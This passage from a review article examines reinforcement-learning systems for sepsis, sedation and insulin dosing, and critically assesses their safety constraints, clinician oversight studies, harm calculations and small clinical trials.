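where $V_r$ is the expected total reward, $V_c$ is the expected total safety cost, and $\bar c$ is the most that the designers will accept. A policy that exceeds the limit is not an allowed solution, however many lives it appears to save.

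*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to sepsis, using 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The limits required an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The method also learned a boundary around the combinations of patient state and dose found in the records, and limited how often the policy could cross it. The constrained policy agreed with the doctors' decisions 55% of the time with this boundary and almost never without it.

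The constraint applies to the average across patients. If the limit is one hour of low oxygen per patient, a policy still meets it when one patient in 20 has low oxygen for 20 hours and the rest have none. The mathematical guarantee is that the policy will meet the limits and come close to the best achievable reward with a probability of at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$, where β is the accepted risk of leaving the recorded region within a set number of steps and δ is the risk of an error in estimating from limited data. If both are 5%, the probability is at least 70%.

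The proof assumes plentiful data, smoothly varying probabilities and a patient whose next state depends only on the dose and the recorded state. If the records omit the doctors' reasons for a dose, the model will predict the wrong response to it, and a policy that meets the limits in the model may break them with real patients. The experiments also used simpler approximations in place of the proof's boundary. Yan and colleagues report an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care. No patient received the policy's doses, so this estimate has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's high scores.

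### Filters at the moment of treatment

A run-time filter checks each dose before the system gives or recommends it, and replaces any dose that breaks a rule. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) compared such a filter with constraints applied in training, using a sepsis benchmark derived from MIMIC-III and four rules based on international guidelines. The policy trained with constraints still broke a rule in 22.88% of cases, the lowest rate among the learning methods tested. Adding a filter cut this to 0.41%.

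A filter can guarantee that the system never gives a forbidden dose, whatever the policy has learned. This requires correct measurements, well-chosen rules and a permitted dose for every situation. For the AI Clinician, a filter covering the four scenarios could have eliminated all 20,079 hazardous choices without retraining.

The harder problem is choosing what to give in place of an unsafe dose. Imrie and colleagues describe replacing an unsafe action with one known to be safe, but no sepsis dose is safe for everyone. Giving nothing is hazardous in scenario A, as is giving a lot of fluid in scenario D. An automatic device would need a fallback mode for such cases. A filter also can't enforce an outcome such as 92% oxygen saturation, because that depends on how the patient responds.

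Zhang and Mi's filter changed about 21% of decisions, so a hospital using it would be following a substantially different policy from the one the algorithm learned. Researchers would have to evaluate the policy and the filter together.

### Calling a clinician when the system is uncertain

A system could also act by itself in familiar cases and ask for help in the rest. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, trained five networks to estimate the value of each treatment and measured how much they disagreed:

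$$u=\tanh\left(\max_a\frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a|}\right)$$

For treatment $a$, $\mu_a$ is the average of the five estimates and $\sigma_a$ is their standard deviation. The tanh function keeps the score below 1, and the system requests expert input when the score exceeds 0.2. If the estimates for the treatment with the most disagreement are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the score is 0.07 and the system continues without expert input. Estimates of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 would raise the score to 0.31, so the system would request expert input.

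This rule guarantees only that the system flags cases where the networks disagree enough. It protects patients if disagreement is a reliable sign of error, but five networks trained on the same confounded records can all make the same mistake. The score also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If every estimate in the first example were 9 points lower, the networks would disagree by the same amount, but the score would rise to 0.61.

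In tests on synthetic patients, the system consulted the expert about 13% of the time. For a policy that makes hourly decisions, that would mean about three questions per patient per day. Qin and colleagues used the questions mainly to collect training examples, and the system sent them to the expert in batches. At the bedside, the clinician would have to answer before the patient received the dose. The system also had a fixed-rule filter, which is important because the networks may agree on a dangerous dose.

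### A reward for pain relief alone

The methods above limit how a policy pursues its reward, but the reward itself may leave out something important. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, studied this problem in 47,144 stays from MIMIC-IV. They trained two policies to set hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other types of sedative. One policy was rewarded only for reducing pain. The other was also penalised, with ten times the weight given to pain, if the patient died in hospital or within 30 days of discharge.

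The researchers then measured how closely the doctors' doses had matched each policy. Mortality was higher when doses were closer to the pain-only policy (correlation 0.119) and lower when they were closer to the combined policy (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy favoured more opioids and less propofol, while the combined policy did the reverse.

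The comparison has the same flaw as the graph of mortality against the AI Clinician's advice, because sicker patients may receive different drugs. The results therefore don't show that the first policy would kill patients or that the second would save them. The combined policy had also learned to favour doses associated with survival, so a negative correlation is partly to be expected. Oddly, agreement with the combined policy was more strongly associated with low pain than agreement with the policy trained only to reduce pain, which suggests that the agreement scores partly reflect which patients were less ill.

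Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. But their study shows that changing the reward can reverse the recommendations for frail patients, even when both policies stay close to the doctors' doses on average. A safety case therefore needs to cover the choice of reward as well as the resulting doses.

### Raising lactate to test a policy

Festor and colleagues checked doses against fixed limits. Researchers can also change one measurement and see whether the recommended treatment moves in a sensible direction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* did this by setting lactate in real patient records to each of 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, and leaving all other measurements unchanged. Guidelines use high lactate as a reason for more intensive treatment, so a policy that recommends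 less treatment as lactate rises needs an explanation.

One of the two models did this. Its average treatment intensity fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the highest levels. The study's abstract describes this as a fall in vasopressor doses, but the measure combined vasopressors with fluid. In a separate test on MIMIC-IV that looked at vasopressors alone, the same model gave lower doses for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

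Developers relying on the usual scores would have preferred this model, which had learned to imitate doctors. Its errors in predicting doctors' doses were much smaller than the other model's, and it scored slightly higher on fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 against 63.4). The other model increased treatment by about 10% as lactate rose.

The study attributes the first model's behaviour to comfort care, since dying patients often have very high lactate while doctors are reducing their treatment. The first model received earlier doses as an input, so it could learn to continue such a reduction. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by retraining the model without those patients. The two models also differed in their inputs and training methods, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

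Changing lactate alone can also create patients who are very unlikely to exist, such as one with extreme lactate and otherwise healthy readings. A strange recommendation for such a patient may not matter in practice. The fall in recommended treatment at moderate lactate levels is more worrying because real patients have such values. The four scenarios could miss it, since a policy can reduce treatment as lactate rises without reaching any of their limits.

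## How intensive care doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice

Safety tests on hospital records assess the doses that a system recommends, but in decision support, patients receive what a doctor prescribes after reading the recommendation. Three experiments have measured how intensive care staff respond to the AI Clinician's sepsis advice or to invented advice of the same kind. The experiments used old patient records or a mannequin, so the advice never affected anyone's treatment.

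### How far prescriptions moved

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors, with a median of 11 years' experience, to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour from patient data on a computer screen. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice. The cases came from 24 patients in MIMIC-III.

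For some patients, a doctor saw only the clinical data. For others, the screen also showed the AI Clinician's recommended doses, those recommended doses with an explanation, or a plot of the doses that doctors in the records had given to patients in the same state. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed prescriptions.

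| Information added | Shift in fluid (mL/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A shift of 90 mL an hour adds up to 360 mL over one of the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. But these figures measure movement in either direction, so chance differences between groups of doctors inflate them. The 70 mL shift for other doctors' doses could easily have been chance (p = 0.87), while both AI shifts were statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. However, they compared each condition with no advice, not with each other, and the gap is only 20 mL an hour. The AI also gave a single number, whereas the plot of other doctors' doses showed a range.

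The explanation made no measurable difference. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. This showed doctors why the software had grouped the patient with certain others, but not why the recommended dose would help. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

What the doctors said about the system didn't predict their behaviour well. Those who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely, and enthusiasm for AI made no significant difference either. On average, the doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system between 2 and 3 out of 5, but its advice still changed the doses they chose. A hospital therefore can't use a staff survey to measure how much a system influences treatment. The experiment also can't show whether the changes in dose were improvements, because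 nobody knows the right doses for these patients.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients each. The researchers chose moments when the recommendation differed from what doctors in the records had most often done. The clinicians received no advice for the first patient, a plain recommendation for the second, a recommendation with an explanation for the third, and five ranked options for the fourth.

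Clinicians made the same choice as the AI for both drugs in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. Explanations made them rate the AI as more useful but didn't make them match its choices more often. From the recordings, the researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups. Seven ignored the advice in every decision. Three followed either all of it or none, depending on how sure they felt, and two always accepted at least part of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by taking the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or giving fluid first and waiting to see whether the patient still needed the vasopressor.

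Doctors can reasonably follow part of the AI Clinician's advice and change the rest, but nobody has evaluated the resulting treatment. The AI Clinician's estimated value assumes that patients get its doses of both fluid and vasopressor at every step, so the estimate no longer applies if a doctor gives the fluid now and holds back the vasopressor for two hours.

The advice also seemed to change decisions without bringing them into line with the AI's. Agreement with the senior doctors' majority choice fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from that choice, only six fully matched the AI's. Part of the fall may be artificial, because the researchers derived the majority choice from the same unadvised decisions that agreed with it 63% of the time. Every clinician also treated the unadvised patient first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed.

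Eleven clinicians said they would want bedside information that the software lacks. For instance, a doctor can raise a patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart, and see whether more fluid is likely to help. Clinicians also objected to the AI Clinician's dose levels, which come from the distribution of past doses. One clinician compared a fluid level of 75 mL over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

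### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Neither experiment could show whether doctors catch dangerous advice, because nobody knew for certain which of the AI Clinician's doses were wrong. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making up the AI's recommendations. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses, saw the recommendation and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, meaning extreme underdoses or overdoses. For example, one sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

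The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop the dose if it were about to reach the patient automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure includes doctors who only asked for a second opinion, so it isn't comparable with the 29%, which excludes such requests.

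The conditions made it easier for the doctors to spot unsafe advice. They were under no time pressure, and they knew that the system had not been evaluated prospectively. A third of the advice was unsafe, and obviously so to most specialists. Badly timed training data can lead a system to recommend an ordinary vasopressor dose after blood pressure has already recovered, and that error would be harder to spot.

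A rejected recommendation can still affect the patient. Festor and colleagues measured influence as the share of the distance to the advised dose that a doctor moved:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms/kg/min of vasopressor, sees advice to give 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The advice's influence is the change in dose divided by the gap between the plan and the advice, which is 0.08 / 0.40, or 0.2. Although the doctor refused the advice, the patient gets 80% more of the drug than first planned. In the simulated ward, influence measured this way didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, and unsafe advice changed vasopressor doses by 0.08 on average. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which helps only where a senior colleague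 is available.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704), but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice. They may have recognised a bad dose mainly by comparing it with the one they had just chosen.

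Colleagues had some influence too. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to accept the AI's dose. Two doctors, both junior, gave in.

### XP1 and XP2, the studies on real wards

The AI Clinician's developers also planned two studies with current patients. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* is the registration for the first, XP1, which was to run the software in shadow mode in two NHS trusts, with a recruitment target of 15. Doctors who were not treating the patients would say what dose they would give, see the AI's dose, and then answer again. They would also rate each AI dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* dates the ethics committee's opinion to January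 2022 and gives a planned duration of about 19 months.

According to the registration, the system could cut sepsis mortality by an estimated 10% in relative terms. The AI Clinician's score in the 2018 paper implied a much larger reduction, of more than half.

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the software in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with a target sample size of 64. The aim was to test feasibility before a large randomised trial, so the main measures include software failures, delays and missing data. Doctors would say whether each recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if it were about to be given automatically.

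The last question is directly relevant to automatic treatment, because a doctor may disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop. But the answers would probably make supervision look more effective than it is. In the study, a doctor at the bedside responds to a software prompt about one dose. An automatic pump would keep giving doses, and the doctor would have to notice a bad one without being prompted. False alarms are also a problem. If doctors stopped 29% of safe doses, as they did in the simulated ward, they would needlessly interrupt a pump that changed its dose every hour about seven times per patient per day.

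XP2 was also too small to establish safety. Even if all 64 participants were patients and none received an unsafe recommendation, the true share of patients who receive one could still be as high as 4.6%.

The investigators appear to have published no results from either study as of December 2026. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) gives June 2023 as the planned completion date, and the investigators haven't updated the entry since February 2023. The simulated ward therefore remains the best evidence on what doctors would do with these doses.

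### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, which includes failing to look for contrary evidence once an answer is on the screen, can be severe. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, on choosing antidepressants, explanations didn't prevent deliberately poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

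Specialists in the simulated ward did much better than the general practitioners, possibly because they were working in their own field, the errors were extreme, and they had already committed to a dose. Review is weaker when the doctor has no firm answer to compare with the AI's, and clinicians may be most willing to consider the AI's advice in those cases. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, reports that five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine steps in sepsis, such as the first fluids, but more receptive for complex ones, such as the choice of vasopressor. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but if it held more widely it would be worrying, because complex decisions are the hardest to check.

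Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because doctors start to dismiss useful warnings along with unhelpful ones. A hospital can reduce alert fatigue by showing less advice, but doctors may stop checking the remaining advice if it is nearly always right.

Loss of skill would weaken review more slowly than automation bias. Doctors in the simulated ward could tell that the advice was wrong by working out a dose themselves, and doctors who see the AI's dose every hour have less reason to do that. Junior doctors are most at risk, since they would be learning to dose with the AI's answer already in view. They asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, but that safeguard only works if senior doctors keep their own judgement. The experiments couldn't measure loss of skill because they lasted an hour or less per doctor. Asking doctors to enter their own dose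 before seeing the AI's, as XP1 planned to do, should help against both automation bias and loss of skill, but every decision would take longer.

### How much harm gets past a doctor

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are unsafe, $c$ the share of those that the doctor catches, and $r$ the share of safe recommendations that the doctor wrongly rejects. After rejecting advice, the doctor chooses another dose, which is unsafe with probability $h$. The share of patients' doses that are unsafe is then

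$$H=e(1-c)+h\,\big[ec+(1-e)r\big]$$

The first term is unsafe advice that gets through. The second is the doctors' own errors in the cases where they overrule the machine.

Suppose $c$ = 83% and $r$ = 29%, as in the simulated ward, and 2% of doctors' own doses are unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, the doctor catches 41.5 of them on average and misses 8.5. The doctor also rejects 275.5 of the 950 safe ones. The 317 replacement doses include about 6.3 unsafe ones, which brings the total to 14.8 unsafe doses. The table gives this total for other error rates, and for a less attentive doctor who catches only half of the unsafe advice.

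| Unsafe recommendations | AI dose given automatically | Doctor catches 83% | Doctor catches 50% | Doctor without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 20 |
| 2% | 20 | 9.4 | 15.9 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 23.9 | 56.2 | 20 |

At an error rate of 5%, the attentive doctor with AI does better than the doctor or the AI alone, but the less attentive doctor with AI does worse than a doctor without it. The advice is worth having only if doctors catch more than about 72% of the errors, and the confidence interval for that share in the simulated ward starts at 75%.

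If fewer than about 0.7% of recommendations are unsafe, having doctors review them does more harm than good, because doctors replace safe doses with riskier ones. This is the strongest numerical case for automatic treatment, but developers would have to show that the error rate is that low. To be 95% confident of it, they would need about 430 independent recommendations in a row with none judged unsafe by someone able to recognise an unsafe dose.

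The calculation assumes that doctors are no more likely to make mistakes with the patients for whom the AI errs than with other patients. In practice, both may fail with the same difficult patients, especially since the AI learned from doctors' decisions. The calculation also treats all safe doses as equally good. If the AI's safe doses were better than the doctor's, rejecting 29% of them would lose part of the benefit. The AI can improve on doctors only by sometimes disagreeing with them, and a reviewer who checks its advice against usual practice will tend to reject the better recommendations along with the dangerous ones.

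Hospitals can't judge how well doctors review the system's advice from how often they overrule it. In the example with 5% unsafe advice, the attentive doctor rejects 31.7% of recommendations. A doctor who rejected 31.7% at random would have the same override rate but catch only 31.7% of the unsafe doses, and about 40 unsafe doses per 1,000 would reach patients instead of 15. To tell the two doctors apart, a hospital has to know which recommendations were unsafe, for example by planting some in a simulation. The same problem arises wherever a doctor's approval is the safeguard, as in Utah's prescribing trials.

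### Offering several acceptable doses

One way to make better use of the doctor is to have the software recommend a set of options. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed an algorithm for learning such a "set-valued policy". A dose combination $a$ joins the set for state $s$ if

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of the best possible treatment from that state onward, and ζ is the loss that the designers will accept, such as 5%. If the best value is 80, every option worth at least 76 qualifies. The doctor can then choose among them based on factors the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

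The value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ assumes that the doctor will pick the worst option in the set at every later step. Without this precaution, small losses could compound. A doctor who gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions would end with only about 40% of the original value.

Tang and colleagues tried the method on 20,940 sepsis patients, with 750 states and 25 dose combinations like the AI Clinician's. On a critical care doctor's advice, they replaced the fluid levels with amounts that doctors order, the highest being more than two litres. With ζ at 5%, half the states had more than one option, and the options were usually similar amounts of the same drug.

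The options in a set aren't always as equivalent as the name suggests, and could differ by two deaths per 100 patients. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, so without discounting, a value of 80 means 90% of patients survive and a value of 76 means 88% do. The margin is also a percentage of the value, so it is wider for healthier patients. Tang and colleagues found more options in healthier states and suggest that treatment matters less for stable patients, but the wider margin would produce some of that pattern.

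In some states, the algorithm rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients may be so ill that the outcome is much the same either way. Sparse or confounded records could produce the same result. A doctor who sees both extremes on one list knows that the software can't distinguish between them, which a single recommendation would not show. An automatic device has no doctor to choose, so its designers would need to add a rule, such as always giving the lowest dose in the set.

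### Advising on selected decisions

The software can also withhold advice when it would make little difference. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, applied this idea to loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove excess fluid. They used records of 36,570 admissions of patients who needed oxygen at a Michigan hospital. The policy sorts patients into 60 states and decides once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give the drug.

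In 36 of these states, the researchers judged that neither choice would change the outcome much, and the policy leaves the choice to the doctor. In another 22, it recommends what most doctors already do. In the remaining two, it always recommends the diuretic, which doctors gave only about a third of the time. The policy would have contradicted the doctor on 3,858 of 53,591 patient-days in the test data, or about one in 14, and those two states account for half of the disagreements. Lee and colleagues present limiting recommendations in this way as a remedy for alert fatigue.

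Deferring also makes the policy easier to evaluate, because more of the old records match it. The effective sample size on the 6,805 test admissions was 3,168, or about 47%. When the researchers removed the deferral step, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data.

Lee and colleagues estimate that the policy would lower hospital mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval just includes no benefit. Among the 2,152 patients who passed through either of the two unusual states, estimated mortality falls from 3.8% to 2.2%. These patients were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which may be why doctors withheld the diuretic. If doctors withheld it mainly from patients whose frailty isn't in the records, this confounding would make the diuretic look better than it is. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and call for prospective testing.

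Such testing is more manageable with only two states to check than for a policy that recommends a new sepsis dose every four hours. A trial could randomise the advice only for patients in those two states. But this policy is less suited to automatic treatment, because it defers to a doctor in states that cover 59% of patient-days, and a device working alone would need another rule for those days.

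## RL-DITR: learned insulin doses tested in hospital patients

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many patients eventually have to inject it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years, while too much can leave a patient confused or unconscious within hours. Insulin dosing suits RL better than sepsis treatment does, because glucose readings show within hours how well a dose worked.

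Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe RL-DITR, which recommends doses of injected insulin for hospital patients. DITR stands for "dynamic insulin titration regimen", where titration means adjusting a dose step by step. RL-DITR only advises a doctor, unlike insulin pumps that dose automatically. But patients have received doses it recommended, which is rare for a policy learned from records.

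### A simulated patient to practise on

The researchers used the records of 12,981 patients at two Shanghai hospitals. They divided each day into seven periods, one before and one after each meal and one at bedtime. Staff measure glucose and give insulin around meals, so these periods match the timing of treatment decisions better than four-hour windows do in intensive care.

The researchers first trained a patient model on these records. It condenses a patient's history into a state, then predicts the next state, glucose value and reward after a given dose. The policy chooses a dose between 1 and 40 units, the patient model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. The policy can therefore try doses that no doctor gave, without putting patients at risk.

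This practice is only as good as the patient model, whose glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL). With errors of that size, a patient with a predicted glucose of 6.0 mmol/L could easily be at 3.9, the threshold for low glucose. The test also covered only doses that doctors had chosen. If doctors cut the dose for patients who had stopped eating, and the missed meals weren't in the records, the model would incorrectly predict the effect of a larger dose.

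Training the policy means minimising a sum of three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{records}}+\varepsilon_1L_{\text{model}}+\varepsilon_2L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term favours recorded doses that led to high rewards. The second does the same for doses tried on the patient model. The third penalises differences from the doctors' doses. This imitation term keeps most recommendations close to ordinary practice, but it isn't a safety constraint, because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

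The reward for each glucose reading runs from −1 to 1. The formula as printed would score every reading −1, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. With its constants arranged in the standard way, the reward peaks at about 112 mg/dL, falls to 0 at 70 and 180, and reaches −1 at about 219. Any reading below 70 also scores −1. A reading of 30, which can be fatal, gets the same score as a reading of 65 or 250, so the reward gives the policy no extra incentive to avoid a severe low.

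### From old records to the bedside

On held-out records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units, less than those of the other methods tested. This figure measures how closely the system matched the doctors, although Wang and colleagues present it as better optimisation. A system that copied the doctors exactly would score zero without improving treatment. The researchers also found the best glucose control in patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, but this comparison has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's mortality graph.

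Next, 15 physicians and RL-DITR chose doses for 40 past patients. A panel of three endocrinologists, each with at least 15 years' experience, set the reference doses.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel (units) |
|---|---|
| Senior physicians (8–20 years' experience) | 0.95 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
| Junior physicians (1–3 years) | 1.46 |

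RL-DITR agreed with the panel on the direction of the change and came within 20% of the panel's dose in 81% of 226 decisions. The other 42 decisions matter more for safety and are hard to judge from an average error. In a blinded review of 40 cases from a third hospital, experts preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Both comparisons measure expert opinion, since no patient received the competing doses.

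The researchers then connected the system to live records at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside and used those they accepted. They repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks, and their adoption rate rose to 77.5%. Wang and colleagues see this as growing trust, but it could also be the start of automation bias, and the adoption rate isn't enough to distinguish the two.

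### The trial in 16 patients

Between June and October 2022, 16 patients at Zhongshan Hospital each took part in a trial for up to five days. RL-DITR read their records and displayed recommended doses on the hospital's prescribing screen. The physician in charge confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Wang and colleagues don't report whether nurses or patients gave the injections, but the software delivered no insulin itself. The system therefore served as decision support, although they call its design "closed-loop".

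Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations and turned down about one in ten.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average fingertip glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 10.0 mmol/L | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Patients spent about 17 minutes with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L on the first day and 19 minutes on the last. No patient had a severe low, defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or an episode that required another person's help. No patient developed very high glucose with ketosis, a build-up of acids in the blood.

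Average glucose improved greatly, but the trial had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from RL-DITR. The patients had come into hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled, and they ate standard meals while doctors reviewed their insulin every day. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting value of 11, which is the same drop they later measured with RL-DITR.

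### How many patients a safety claim needs

If each patient has a probability $p$ of a severe event, the chance that $n$ patients all avoid one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 16 patients, the limit is 17.1%, or about one patient in six. The true rate is probably much lower, but the trial can't show that. Even if 4% of patients had severe events, a trial of 16 patients would have none about half the time.

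For larger trials, the limit is close to $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a trial needs 2,995 patients with no events. If one patient has an event, it needs about 4,740.

These patients also have to resemble the people who will use the system. According to its registry entry, the Fudan University trial, *Insulin Titration System Based on Deep Learning*, excludes people with severe kidney disease, in whom insulin lasts longer and low blood sugar is more likely. Even if thousands of patients without kidney disease had no events, that would be little evidence about the risk to those who have it.

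A rate of 1 in 1,000 here would apply to a stay of at most five days. If the risk stayed the same over a year of continuous treatment, about 7% of patients would have a severe event.

Comparing the system with doctors would require still more patients. If 1 in 1,000 patients has a severe event under ordinary care, a randomised trial would need about 12,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. Researchers therefore rely on time spent with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L, which they can measure in every patient, but a system could keep that time short and still cause an occasional severe event.

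The most important limitation for automatic treatment is that physicians screened every dose and rejected one in ten. An automatic version would have given those doses too. Even 3,000 event-free patients would show only that RL-DITR is safe when a physician reviews its doses.

### Randomised trials of other insulin advisers

Wang and colleagues called for a large randomised trial at several hospitals. A group that includes some of the same researchers has published such a trial, but of a different system, iNCDSS. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by iNCDSS or set by senior endocrinologists.

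Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to count the software as no worse than the doctors if the interval stayed above −6, and it did. The two groups spent similar amounts of time between 54 and 70 mg/dL (3.3% and 3.1%), and neither had a severe low. With 75 patients in the software group, the trial can't rule out a rate of severe lows as high as 3.9%.

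Physicians reviewed the software's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial came close to testing the software's own doses. But if the eight they didn't adopt were all dangerous, an automatic version would have given one dangerous dose in every 95.

In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the iNCDSS software with XGBoost rather than RL. XGBoost combines many decision trees to predict a value, in this case an insulin dose. In their own trial of 23 patients, which also had no control group, typical daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L over a week. Glucose fell more than with RL-DITR, though over a longer period. RL may still have advantages, but these trials don't demonstrate any.

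No randomised trial of RL-DITR appears to have followed. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and included seven. One is the iNCDSS trial, and RL isn't among the types of system they list. Another trial, Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, is under way with patients who are in hospital for other illnesses and whose glucose may be less predictable. It aims to enrol 140 patients and was still recruiting in August 2025. If the 70 patients in its software group had no severe events, the upper limit on the rate of such events would be 4.2%.

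### Insulin after heart surgery

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first 24 hours after heart surgery, when stress often raises glucose even in people without diabetes. "Distributional" means that the system estimates the whole range of rewards that might follow a dose, as well as the average. It can therefore represent a small chance of dangerously low glucose separately from the average, but this protects patients only if the system gives bad outcomes extra weight when it chooses a dose.

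The researchers trained 200 models on MIMIC-IV records and kept the one that scored best on 920 test patients. Its estimated reward on those patients was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the doctors. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the model scored −0.63 and the doctors −1.02, so its advantage was about 70% smaller. Choosing the best of 200 models on the test patients probably inflated the first result.

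GLUCOSE's scores come from fitted Q-evaluation on hourly data, so they may reflect the timing errors that Frost and colleagues found when they divided MIMIC-IV insulin records into one-hour windows.

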